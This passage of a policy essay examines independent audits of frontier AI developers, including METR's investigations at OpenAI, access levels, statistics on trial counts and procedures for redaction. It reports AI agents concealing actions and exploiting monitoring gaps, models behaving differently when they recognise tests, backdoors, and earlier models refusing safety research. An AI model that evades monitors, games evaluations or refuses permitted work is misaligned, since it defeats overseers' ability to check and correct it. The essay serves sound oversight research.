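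The exercise found weaknesses in the monitoring, though METR thought none severely undermined the report's major claims. Charnock and colleagues call it the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems, but say it was limited by having few evaluators, little time and a narrow range of activity.

The investigation at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack had a different purpose, to find out why something had gone wrong. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the most detailed account of any audit so far. METR and OpenAI agreed on the scope on 29 July 2026, and the on-site work began that evening. The team consisted of two METR employees and a Redwood researcher under contract to METR.

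The investigators had seven questions to answer. Six of them were close to questions in a post METR had published the day before, such as what the agents' reasoning was and whether they had tried to conceal their actions. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the design of the hacking test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The company also set the dates the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July. The scope excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the company's plans to put things right.

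The main evidence was a set of transcripts, each a log of one agent's actions and reasoning. On the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After each of these visits, the investigators wrote up their doubts about the data, and OpenAI invited them back. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simpler search for agents that had used the main message board. The investigators already had some of these, so the total came to about 1,300. The extra visits therefore gave them more time and a set of transcripts that no longer depended on OpenAI's first idea of which agents mattered.

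They also checked the new set for gaps by taking 100 random messages from the board and looking for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. Other evaluators could use the same check whenever a developer gives them a selection of records.

The investigators spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers could not either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it. The investigators had no direct access to infrastructure data, but they could request more datasets and received several. They relied largely on OpenAI's word for some claims, such as that the transcripts were unredacted, and said they had noticed no evidence to the contrary.

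Three people could not read more than a thousand very long logs in six days, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. These agents made errors that the team sometimes took a while to notice. Worse, about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack had run on the same model. METR writes that it cannot rule out that the model lied in its analysis, though METR noticed no specific case. Any audit on this scale will probably face the same difficulty, and a developer can ease it by letting evaluators use a rival's model on the developer's premises.

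METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI also raised the rate limit on that access tenfold between the first visit and the third. Without this help, the investigators could hardly have analysed the data in the time they had. The size of the investigation therefore depended on how much access OpenAI was willing to give.

OpenAI's comments on the drafts covered more than factual errors and confidential information. In response, METR made corrections and revised the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. METR stands by its substantive conclusions but admits that its wish not to discourage developers from inviting investigators in future affected some judgement calls. Few evaluators are this candid, and the admission helps readers understand why some passages may sound mild.

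The confidential report to OpenAI contained more than 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public version, which appeared on 26 August, so METR paraphrased others and put the paraphrases in curly brackets. The report opens with a one-sentence statement that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the conclusions.

METR had used almost the same statement on redactions earlier in the year. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) came from a pilot exercise in which four developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR also wrote a private report for each company, according to its announcement as reproduced in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. The companies could decide which of their non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control. The statement on redactions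 is probably METR's closest equivalent to a standard form, and a reader can understand it without knowing the contract.

From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each had a researcher at OpenAI to test the company's system for monitoring its agents, so this work overlapped with the Hugging Face investigation. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. They had an escort on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the building. They found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but the researchers had not verified the fixes.

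OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the work ended. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had redacted. In August, by contrast, METR had been able to tell readers of the Hugging Face report whether the redactions mattered. The two audits overlapped and involved the same company and the same two evaluators, but the difference in disclosure terms affects how far anyone can trust the published text. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

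### Reports and terms still to come

METR's next investigation at Anthropic became public on 9 September 2026, with a promise to publish the terms of access. As of 23 November, METR's list of posts included neither a report nor those terms. Reuters has since reported some conditions of METR's employee-level access to Anthropic, but it is unclear whether they apply to this investigation.

In its July post on investigating incidents, METR said it wants investigators to be able to search a model's training data for similar episodes, according to The Decoder. A more thorough investigation would remove parts of that data and study how the model's behaviour changes. The investigators at OpenAI could do neither, since the origins of the behaviour were out of scope. If the Anthropic terms are published, readers can check whether METR obtained more this time.

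OpenAI promised in October to announce contracts with outside assessors, and in November it announced agreements with four firms. It is too early to compare OpenAI's outline of the procedure with how the assessments run.

### Tests by other evaluators

In most outside testing, evaluators query a model through its interface and leave a much less detailed record. Apollo Research, for example, tested the behaviour of an early version of Claude Opus 4, while METR examined Anthropic's argument about the model. The two kinds of work can inform each other, but METR needed Anthropic's permission before it could ask Apollo what it had observed. Confidentiality can therefore limit what evaluators of the same model share with each other, as well as what they share with the public.

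In such cases, readers may learn a result but not how the evaluator reached it. For example, Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 mentions that earlier models sometimes refused to help with AI safety research and that this was "especially prevalent" in the UK AI Security Institute's testing. The passage, which METR quotes in its March review, omits the number of tests, the dates and whether the institute had a chance to check the wording.

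Short deadlines may explain part of the difference. A tester with a few days before a release has little time to describe its methods, let alone write two versions of a report. METR's reviews all covered models already on the market, so no launch date depended on them.

### Which steps recur

The table compares METR's three reviews with the three audits on developers' premises. Some entries in the last column are deliberate experiments by METR, while others are solutions to problems that arose along the way.

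| Step | What recurs | What varied or emerged along the way |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The developer invites the audit or agrees to it | OpenAI added a question of its own to the Hugging Face investigation |
| Scope | A defined subject: a report, a section, a system or an incident | From a whole risk report to seven questions about a few weeks of activity |
| Access | Non-public information and answers from staff | METR describes an assurance checklist and an employee interview only in the October 2025 review. OpenAI supplied more transcripts after METR questioned its selection |
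| Duration | Three weeks for both tests of monitoring systems | Four to ten weeks for the reviews. Two planned days became six at OpenAI |
| Developer's comments | Anthropic read draft reviews, and OpenAI read drafts of the Hugging Face report | METR published two versions in March and May 2026. OpenAI's feedback also led to changes in emphasis and tone |
| Redaction | The developer may remove sensitive information, and METR usually tells readers whether that affected its conclusions | METR and Redwood could not independently disclose redactions in their report on OpenAI's monitoring |
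| Payment | METR's policy is to take no payment but accept free use of models | METR put a value on the free use only in the Hugging Face report, at about $400,000 |
| Publication | METR publishes some account of the work | Anthropic held a veto over the March and May reviews. OpenAI allowed only a broad summary of the monitoring test |
| Stated limits | METR names evidence that it could not see or verify | At OpenAI the investigators also estimated how much of the relevant activity their records covered |

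## How much access does an evaluator need, and who decides?

How much access an evaluator needs depends on the claim it is testing. If a developer says that its model never writes malware, a single example refutes the claim, and a few hundred queries may be enough to find one. But querying the model cannot show whether the developer's staff read the alerts from its monitoring system. That evidence is in logs and employees' memories, and so far developers have nearly always decided whether outsiders can have access to it.

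### What each kind of access can test

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, January 2026) considers access to the model, information about it and time to examine it separately. Charnock is also the lead author of the later proposal on embedded assessments.

The simplest form of access lets the evaluator only write inputs and read outputs. The evaluator can then test claims about how the model responds, such as that it refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent. The version tested also matters. SecureBio says it tests pre-release versions as close as possible to the one the developer will deploy, with the same tools and reasoning settings, so its results should apply to the product people will use.

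A refusal reveals little about what the model can do. The model may lack the knowledge, it may have it but decline because of its training, or a separate filter may have blocked the answer. The difference matters if someone later gets round the filter or steals the model. Queries are also a poor way to find a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off, because the evaluator would have to guess the trigger.

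Developers can solve part of this problem without exposing the model's internals. They can supply a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests, and let evaluators switch off the filters. An evaluator can then test the claim that the model could not give dangerous help even if its safeguards failed. Running the same requests on the protected version shows how much the safeguards reduce such help. If the developer also reveals the model's chain of thought, the evaluator may be able to tell when the model worked out the right answer but gave a worse one.

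Evaluators can also learn from versions of a model saved during training. In their proposal on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues cite research in which OpenAI's o3 model remarked more often that it was being tested as training progressed, with the rate rising from 2 per cent to over 20 per cent during one stage. Other worrying behaviour can appear partway through training and then become invisible, so an evaluator who sees only the finished model could miss it. All these methods still depend on text, so they can miss abilities that prompting fails to bring out and cannot establish that the written reasoning is complete.

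Access to the model's internals comes in degrees. With grey-box access, evaluators can see log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each possible next word or word fragment. They can also fine-tune the model, that is, train it further on their own examples. If a little extra training brings out a dangerous skill, the model probably had most of that skill already. With white-box access, evaluators can also read and alter activations, the numbers the model computes while it processes a request. Anthropic's researchers used this level of access to suppress Claude Sonnet 4.5's recognition that it was being tested.

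Internal access gives an evaluator a better chance of testing whether a model is concealing an ability. Most of the evidence for white-box methods comes from models that anyone can download. In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues wrote that no outside evaluator had yet piloted these methods on a closed model. Even complete access to one model doesn't show how the company uses it or whether the company has a riskier model that it hasn't mentioned.

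To check claims about the company, evaluators need access to its documents, staff and live systems. Documents can show that the developer tested its monitoring only against weak attacks. Staff can explain what nobody wrote down, including where practice differs from policy. With live systems, evaluators can test whether safeguards work together. During METR's three-week exercise at Anthropic, for example, its researcher found a bug that left calls by subagents (helpers that an AI agent launches) unmonitored, and querying the finished model would not have revealed it.

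These sources also have weaknesses, so Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to check each against the others. Employees may censor themselves in front of an evaluator or move sensitive discussions to another channel. An evaluator's test attack on a live monitoring system can set off false alarms, so a developer might label the evaluator's traffic to filter them out. The evaluator could then test whether the system raises an alert, but not whether staff respond properly to one they believe is real. METR's account of the Anthropic exercise mentions no test of how staff escalated or reviewed alerts.

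### How thin access leads to wrong answers

An evaluator with only a week or two to test a model can miss a dangerous capability (a false negative) or overestimate what the model can do (a false positive). Evaluators with so little time tend to rely on standard prompts and public benchmarks. They may see the model fail a task but have no time to build the software that would let it use tools, or to rerun tests that crashed. They could also count a laboratory protocol as a success because it looks expert, even though it would not work. Developers would presumably like to avoid false positives, so they have their own reason to allow more access.

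The January paper combines model access, information and time into three access levels:

- Access Level 1 (AL1) covers queries, including queries to helpful-only versions, with visible reasoning and filters that evaluators can switch off. The developer provides mostly brief information and at least 20 business days. This may suit a minor update or a model that poses little risk.
- Access Level 2 (AL2) adds fine-tuning, log-probabilities, the filters' responses and a detailed description of the developer's own testing methods. The minimum time is the same. It may suit a model with a significant jump in capability.
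- Access Level 3 (AL3) adds full access to the model's internals, a breakdown of its training data and complete internal test reports, with more than 20 business days to use them. It may suit cases where the decision to release a model depends on the results.

Charnock and colleagues think developers could provide AL2 now. They match their levels to the EU code's different standards of "appropriate" access, but acknowledge that the code is open to interpretation. By their measure, SecureBio's four days with Astra were too few even for AL1, regardless of what else OpenAI provided.

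More of one kind of access can only partly make up for a lack of another. Log-probabilities, for example, save time by letting evaluators reach a reliable estimate from fewer samples. But extra documents are of little use to evaluators who have no time to read them, and a backdoor may remain very hard to find through queries even if the evaluator has the full training data.

### Why query access is the minimum

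In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) ask which kind of access an audit cannot do without. They compare access to the training data, the training procedure, the model's "skeleton" (its structure without the learned values) and the trained model itself. The first three can all reveal problems. Around 2017, for instance, Facebook's ranking formula gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes, which spread emotional and often low-quality posts. An evaluator who had seen the formula could have asked the company to justify it. But the same data, procedure or skeleton can produce models that behave quite differently, so an evaluator with only these cannot tell how the finished system will behave.

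Cen and Alur conclude that evaluators need access to the trained model, and that developers should at least let them query it. Queries yield evidence about the actual system and expose few trade secrets. Evaluators can run them before release and use the same test on models with different designs. Cen and Alur do not think queries are always enough, because they don't show evaluators what the developer intended or whether it followed good practice.

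In 2024, Cen and Alur argued that results from querying an AI system are "guaranteed to be faithful to how the AI system would behave in practice", unlike those from human staff, who can act differently when they know someone is watching. Tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 a year later suggest that models can do this too. Query access is still a sensible minimum, but it provides weaker evidence than it seemed to in 2024. Cen and Alur do list manipulation of audits among the problems that need more work.

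### An audit as a hypothesis test

To decide when evaluators need more than queries, Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test, the standard statistical method for deciding whether evidence is strong enough to reject an assumption. Let g(f) be the amount by which an AI system f exceeds some limit, so that the system complies if g(f) ≤ 0. For example, if a model may give harmful answers to at most 1 per cent of a defined set of requests, g(f) is the true rate of harmful answers minus 0.01. The evaluator cannot observe the true rate and has to infer it.

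An evaluator must either presume that the system complies and look for evidence strong enough to reject that, or presume that it does not comply and look for evidence strong enough to clear it. This choice can decide whether a model passes. Suppose the evaluator sends ten requests and gets no harmful answers. If it presumed compliance, the model passes because the evaluator found no evidence against it. If it presumed non-compliance, the model does not pass, because a model that gave harmful answers just over 1 per cent of the time would still produce ten clean answers in about nine out of ten such tests.

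Cen and Alur compare this choice to the burden of proof in law. Under a presumption of compliance, the evaluator must prove a violation, so a developer with something to hide does best by disclosing as little as possible. Under a presumption of noncompliance, the developer has a reason to open its records because the evaluator needs enough evidence to clear the model.

Cen and Alur give the example of New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. They say the law requires statistically significant results without specifying which presumption to test. Statistical significance can only justify rejecting a presumption. If an evaluator presumes that a hiring tool is fair, and it is, no amount of data will produce a statistically significant finding that it is fair.

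For Cen and Alur, whether to presume compliance or non-compliance depends on context. There is a good case for presuming non-compliance when a frontier model could cause a catastrophe, because the developer holds most of the evidence and can produce it more easily than anyone else. But a safe model may then fail to pass because the evaluator ran too few tests.

The evaluator also has to decide how often it is willing to be wrong and what to assume about how the evidence arises. It can then calculate how much evidence it needs.

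### How many trials are enough?

Suppose an evaluator presumes that a model fails at a rate of at least p, runs n trials and sees no failures. If the trials are independent and each fails with probability p, the chance of that clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The evaluator can exclude a failure rate of p with 95 per cent confidence only if this chance is at most 0.05:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which means n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

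For a failure rate of 1 per cent, the right-hand side is about 298.1, so the evaluator needs 299 clean trials. For 0.1 per cent, it needs 2,995. The number of trials needed is approximately 3 divided by p.

An evaluator working to a deadline might be able to run ten trials at once, day and night. If each trial is a two-hour task for an AI agent, the evaluator can complete 120 trials a day.

| Failure rate to exclude | Clean trials needed | Time at 120 trials a day |
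|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 59 | Half a day |
| 1 per cent | 299 | 2.5 days |
| 0.1 per cent | 2,995 | 25 days |
| 0.01 per cent | 29,956 | About 250 days |

In four days, this evaluator could run 480 trials and exclude failure rates above about 0.6 per cent. Excluding rates above 0.1 per cent would take nearly all four weeks of a 20-business-day period, leaving no time to prepare tests or fix broken ones. An evaluator capped at 1,000 queries can at best exclude rates above about 0.3 per cent, however skilled it is, and only if it observes no failures. Any failure increases the number of trials needed. After one failure, the evaluator needs 473 trials in total to exclude a rate of 1 per cent.

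Rare failures matter when a model has many users. If a model fails once in 1,000 requests, an evaluator who runs 299 trials has a 74 per cent chance of seeing no failure. With a million such requests a day, the model would fail about 1,000 times.

The calculation also overstates what the evaluator can conclude, because it assumes that trials are independent, and real trials seldom are. Suppose the evaluator writes 30 prompts and runs each ten times. If the model always responds to a given prompt in the same way, those 300 trials provide only as much information as 30, and the evaluator can exclude only failure rates above 9.5 per cent. Writing 300 different prompts is better but takes longer, so a short deadline weakens the result in this way too.

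A second problem is that p is an average over the requests the evaluator chose, whereas attackers search for a request that works. A method that defeats the safeguards every time could be extremely rare in a random sample. Evaluators can search too, by choosing each query based on earlier answers. Cen and Alur expect this to catch more violations for the same rate of false alarms, but the simple formula no longer applies.

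A model's ability to recognize tests is harder to deal with. If a model behaves well whenever a situation looks like a test, all the trials err in the same direction, and running more of them only makes the evaluator more confident in the wrong figure. The model may also change before release, and the January paper warns that the version evaluators receive 20 business days beforehand may differ too much from the public version.

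Testing many presumptions at once adds to the risk of error. If an evaluator tests 20 separate presumptions, all of them true, and each test has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting its presumption, the evaluator has a 64 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting at least one. Reusing the same data in later audits also makes the statistical results less reliable.

Deeper access can reduce the number of trials needed. With log-probabilities, an evaluator might see directly that a model had a one-in-10,000 chance of giving a particular short answer, without running 30,000 trials. Log-probabilities help less with long tasks, which can go wrong in countless ways.

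### The four AI Assurance Levels

The access levels in the January paper describe what a developer provides, while Brundage and colleagues' AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how much confidence the findings deserve, taking into account the whole company as well as the model. The table summarises them.

| Level | Typical access | Duration | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Queries to several versions, with filters off and reasoning visible. A few documents and written statements from the company | A few weeks to a few months | The evaluator found no glaring problems in one system but relied heavily on the company's word |
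| AAL-2, moderate | Some model internals, samples of logs, decision records, past incidents and interviews across departments | Months at least | In the areas sampled, practice matches policy. Deliberate concealment could escape notice |
| AAL-3, high | Full internals of all models, training data and authority to examine any system or decision | Several years, with continuous monitoring | Most concealment and corner-cutting would come to light, but not the most sophisticated deception |
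| AAL-4, very high | All of the above, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections and several independent teams | Continuous | Even fairly small hidden training runs would come to light |

At AAL-1, an evaluator might report that, in three weeks, it found no evidence that a model could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. At AAL-2, it could report that it had repeated the company's own tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure. The second finding covers more but still depends on the sample being representative and the company being honest. At AAL-3, the evaluator no longer has to rely on the company's honesty in most matters. It could compare the company's records of computing power with the training runs it knows about to look for missing runs.

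Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. With "very high uncertainty", they estimate that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the top two levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they judged AAL-3 at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, but thought AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if serious investment began soon.

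Employee-like access alone doesn't bring an audit up to AAL-3. METR's arrangement at Anthropic, for instance, excludes the model's architecture, whereas an evaluator at AAL-3 could examine any system. An audit's level also doesn't last indefinitely, because a developer can change a filter or give a model a new tool the day after the audit ends. AAL-1 findings in particular soon go out of date.

### Who decides?

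No developer has to provide any of these levels of access unless a law or contract requires it. The January paper lists options for how much information a company might share, depending on how it weighs accurate testing against secrecy. This is a fair description of current practice, but the company does all the weighing, and the people whom an undetected capability might harm have no say. The arrangement works worst when readers presume that a model is safe until someone proves otherwise, because the developer, which controls the evidence, then gains from withholding it.

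Access parity takes part of the decision away from the developer by giving evaluators the same access as employees who do similar work. Anthropic has adopted this rule in principle. Charnock and colleagues name two groups of employees for comparison, the staff who assess risks and senior researchers in alignment (the work of making models behave as intended). A developer that wanted to keep evaluators away from a system would have to keep those employees away too, which would hamper its own safety work.

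How much an evaluator sees under parity depends on which employees the developer chooses for the comparison. Alignment researchers may be able to run experiments on unfinished models, while a risk analyst may only read reports about them. If the company tells its risk team little, parity gives evaluators equally little information. Charnock and colleagues also use the comparison to reassure developers, suggesting that developers limit evaluators to what the relevant staff can see, which makes parity a maximum as well as a minimum. Even with the same access, a newcomer lacks employees' knowledge of whom to ask, which files matter and what happened last year.

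Charnock and colleagues also propose requiring developers to give a specific reason when they refuse a request. This requirement covers requests that parity does not settle. A specific reason can point to a compromise. For example, a developer that withholds an incident log because it names a customer can remove the name and hand over the rest. Saying only that the log is confidential tells the evaluator nothing, since nearly everything in an embedded assessment is confidential.

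When a company refuses access without adequate justification, Brundage and colleagues want evaluators to draw an adverse inference, which means assuming that the missing evidence would have counted against the company. They cite international and American standards for financial audits as precedents. Those standards are somewhat milder, since an auditor who cannot get enough evidence normally qualifies the opinion or declines to give one. An adverse inference moves the burden of proof to the developer. This would be unfair to a company with a sound reason that it cannot fully explain, so Brundage and colleagues also call for quick, independent mediation of access disputes.

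### Security and trade secrets

Developers have good reasons to refuse some requests. Researchers have shown that log-probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and architecture. A malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a real attack, and a list of weaknesses in a company's filters would help anyone who stole it. Evaluators on the premises may overhear information unrelated to the audit. Evaluators who work for several developers could carry know-how from one to another without meaning to. METR, for example, received non-public information from four rival companies for its *Frontier Risk Report*.

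The risk depends on the kind of access as well as the amount. *Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), from RUSI, a British defence and security institute, includes a matrix that relates access to risk. Google, itself a developer, supported the project.

Evaluators can often use sensitive material without possessing it. A developer can let them run grey-box and even some white-box tests through an interface while the model stays on its own servers. Temporary accounts can expire when the work ends. Newer methods use secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a computer chip where each side can contribute data that the other cannot read. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried one such system, but Brundage and colleagues report that the trials involved only small models not in commercial use.

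Charnock and colleagues argue that on-site work is safer than remote access for the most sensitive material, although it brings outsiders into the building. Remote evaluators need credentials that work over the internet, which an attacker could steal from an evaluator with weak security. On site, the developer can supply the laptop, record its use and stop files from leaving. Other fields have used such controls for years. In American patent cases, experts may read a rival's source code on a secured computer at a law office, where staff log each visit and nobody may take copies. Banks give the European Central Bank's inspectors a lockable room and read-only access to relevant systems.

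Developers can also place controls on the evaluators themselves, including vetting, non-disclosure agreements and a cooling-off period before an evaluator joins a competitor. Some senior American bank examiners must wait a year before taking a paid job at a bank they supervised. Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator bound by a cooling-off period could in some respects pose less risk than an employee, who may be free to join a competitor immediately.

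METR has accepted several of these controls. At the start of the Anthropic review, for example, it let only a small team discuss the company's first draft. In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood researchers tested OpenAI's monitoring system under escort and on company devices, in a separate job from the Hugging Face investigation. The Straits Times reported that they still found several new vulnerabilities, so useful work is possible under strict security, at least in a narrow audit.

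Security and independence conflict most directly over whether developers should monitor evaluators. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers log what evaluators do to detect misuse. Brundage and colleagues want test environments that the developer cannot watch, because a company that knows the tests can prepare its models for them. A full activity log would also show the developer which problems the evaluator suspects. As a compromise, the developer could record which systems an evaluator enters but not the content of its tests, or a third party could keep the detailed log and open it only if there is evidence of a leak.

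The hardest requests concern the controls that confine a company's own AI agents, such as sealed environments and rules on what the agents may send out. Developers have a strong security reason to keep the details secret, and outsiders have an equally strong reason to want them checked independently. Charnock and colleagues consider these controls a priority after the Hugging Face attack, but they know of no embedded assessment that has tested them yet.

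## What does a fair audit procedure require?

A fair audit procedure has to protect the developer, the public and the people who supply the evidence, and their interests often conflict. It guards against the evaluator publishing a careless accusation or letting the developer talk it out of a sound finding, both of which can happen even when the evaluator has excellent access.

An audit puts the developer's reputation and secrets at risk. If a report wrongly states that the developer's safeguards failed, customers may leave before anyone corrects it, and the developer may be unable to rebut the claim without revealing how the safeguards work. The public relies on the report but has no part in the discussions that shape it, so readers cannot tell whether a finding was removed because it was wrong or because the developer disliked it. An engineer who tells an evaluator that a safeguard doesn't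 work may lose her job, and an outside researcher who tests it may face a lawsuit. The engineer will want to stay anonymous, but the developer can answer her claim properly only if it knows what she saw and when.

Brundage and colleagues use "procedural fairness" to mean that the developer can correct errors without swaying the audit's conclusions. Correcting errors protects the developer, and limiting its influence protects the public. The people who supply evidence need separate rules to protect them.

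### From notice to draft

Before work begins, the evaluator should tell the developer what it will examine and what standard it will apply. A developer that learns the standard only from the draft report can fairly complain that it would have kept different records.

Giving a developer too much notice of the exact tests defeats the purpose of an audit, because the developer can prepare for them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want evaluators to protect their criteria against gaming and to define their own measures, rather than confirm results the company obtained by its own methods. Just as universities publish the syllabus but not the exam paper, an evaluator could announce that it will measure how many covert attacks a monitoring system catches, but keep the attacks secret.

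An audit procedure can keep the date of a visit secret. Charnock and colleagues discuss spot checks in which the developer knows roughly when a visit will happen but not the exact day, as with inspections of food and drug factories. They warn that surprise visits are hard to arrange when the developer has to vet the visitors and prepare laptops for them. A standing agreement would make this easier, because the developer could vet the visitors long before they arrive.

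During the audit, the evaluator should record which test, document or employee statement supports each finding. The developer can rerun a test or produce a missing page, but a spoken statement is harder to check.

In its four-month pilot at OpenAI, announced on 16 November 2026, Apollo Research may publish information based on discussions with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish the finding independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may tell readers so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Apollo's summary of these terms.

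This protects OpenAI from a misremembered comment or a junior employee's guess, but it also gives the company a say over the evidence most likely to contradict its official account. Even asking for an attestation could expose the source. If only three engineers know that a monitor was off for a weekend, OpenAI could probably work out who told Apollo. An evaluator can reduce this risk by looking for the same fact in the logs first, or by asking the company to confirm a batch of statements from several teams.

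OpenAI also approves in advance which employees Apollo may interview. If anyone else approaches Apollo's staff, OpenAI has to be involved before a substantive conversation, NPR reports. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. That may work when the evaluator knows whom to ask for, but an employee with a complaint is unlikely to raise it if the company has to know about the conversation first.

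The evaluator then writes a draft that gives reasons for each conclusion. Brundage and colleagues recommend a standard structure for the report, covering scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. Giving reasons helps the developer respond. It can do little with "monitoring is inadequate", but if the draft adds that the monitor missed 18 of 60 attacks, the developer might show that five of the 18 took place on a system outside the scope.

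They also want each finding to state its assumptions and to lapse automatically when an important one no longer holds. If the developer replaces a filter, for instance, a finding about the old filter would expire. This would keep readers from relying on outdated praise and spare the developer from having to keep answering criticism of something it had removed.

### Factual-accuracy review

In the factual-accuracy review, the developer reads the draft and points out errors. Charnock and colleagues would set a time limit for this and leave the final say over what the report contains with the evaluator. They don't specify a number of days. The timetables of METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports in early 2026 suggest that one or two weeks can be enough. If the developer misses the deadline, the evaluator should be free to publish anyway. Otherwise the developer could hold up a report indefinitely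 by not replying.

The evaluator should answer the developer's comments in writing and say which it accepted and which it rejected. The developer then knows that someone considered its objections, and the evaluator needs a reason for each change other than the developer's displeasure.

The review is useful because the developer knows its own systems better than any outside evaluator, but it also lets the developer argue for gentler wording. METR's admission about the Hugging Face report suggests that an evaluator may agree to this without any threat, just to keep developers willing to invite investigators.

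Even strictly factual comments from a developer can bias a report. Suppose a draft contains ten errors that make the developer look worse than it is and ten that make it look better. If the developer corrects only the first ten, every correction is true, but the final report is too favourable. The developer may not intend this, since people tend to check criticism of themselves more carefully than praise. For example, METR's March review repeated the survey miscount that favoured Anthropic, although Anthropic had read a draft. An evaluator could guard against this by asking a named employee of the developer to confirm every factual statement in the draft, including the flattering ones.

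Several rules could limit softening, and each has a cost.

Under a facts-only comment rule, the developer may correct facts but may not argue with the conclusions. In a stricter version, the evaluator sends only the factual passages, so the developer cannot lobby against conclusions it hasn't seen. But then the developer also cannot point out that a conclusion doesn't follow from the facts, which may be a more serious mistake than a factual error. The line between fact and judgement is also hard to enforce. "The monitor missed 18 of 60 attacks" is a fact, while "the monitor often fails" is a judgement that the developer will probably call a factual error.

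A fair audit requires a log of every change. The developer submits all its comments in writing, and the evaluator records each comment, the evidence for it, the resulting change and the reason. Readers can then distinguish corrections from concessions. The log misses whatever people say by phone, and it cannot show where an evaluator softened its report in advance because it expected an objection. Some comments will contain secrets, so the evaluator may be unable to publish the whole log.

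Publishing both the original and corrected versions lets readers compare them, as they could with two of METR's reviews in spring 2026. But it also makes the original mistakes public, and journalists may prefer to quote the harsher version. The comparison is also incomplete if the developer influenced the original version before it was finished.

A combination would probably work best. The developer could see the whole draft and comment on any of it in writing, and the evaluator would publish a short list of every change to a finding, severity rating or recommendation, with reasons. The full log, including minor corrections, could go to the developer's board. Readers would learn about the changes that matter without seeing every early mistake. Charnock and colleagues add that unresolved disagreements could appear alongside the findings. The developer would then have less reason to press for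 changes to the draft, because it could state its case publicly.

### Redaction: an invented case

Suppose a developer uses an automated monitor to check the work of its internal AI agents. Checking every session would be expensive, so the developer has written a rule that selects which ones the monitor reads. An evaluator stages 60 attacks, and the monitor misses 18, all in sessions the rule skips. The evaluator rates this as a serious flaw, and the developer has not fixed it by the time the report is due. The developer replies, correctly, that the selection rule is a trade secret because it makes monitoring much cheaper for it than for its rivals.

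Under a broad redaction rule, the developer may remove anything it considers confidential, and the evaluator may not disclose what is missing. The company removes the selection rule. It also removes the test results, which might lead a rival to guess that such a rule exists, and the severity rating, which makes little sense without them. The public reads:

> The evaluator tested the developer's monitoring of its internal AI agents and recommended ways to improve coverage. The developer is considering these recommendations.

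Every word is true, but most readers would conclude that the monitoring is basically sound.

Under a narrow rule, the developer may remove only specific details that would reveal a secret or help an attacker, and it has to give a reason each time. It may not remove the existence of a finding, its severity or whether the problem remains. The evaluator tells readers whether the missing text matters. The same passage now reads:

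> The monitor missed 18 of 60 simulated attacks. We consider this a serious weakness, which the developer had not corrected when we completed this report. [Removed at the developer's request: the cause of the failures. Reason: trade secret.] The removal does not change our conclusion, but it prevents readers from judging how easily an attacker could exploit the weakness.

The secret is still safe, customers and regulators know what to ask the company, and the next report can state whether the monitor still misses 30 per cent of attacks.

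OpenAI's arrangements with evaluators have included terms near both ends of this range. When METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's monitoring system in July and August, they could not independently disclose redactions. The public summary was still more informative than the one in the hypothetical case. According to The Straits Times, it revealed that agents could have used one exploit to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. A broad rule doesn't guarantee an empty report, but the amount of detail depends on the developer's goodwill.

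Apollo's terms are closer to the narrow rule. OpenAI may request the removal of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. In the invented case, the figure of 18 out of 60 might be removed under these terms, but the conclusion that the monitor has a serious weakness would remain. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the company's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency" and describes OpenAI's agreement to it as an essential part of the pilot. Readers at least learn that something is missing, although they still cannot check it.

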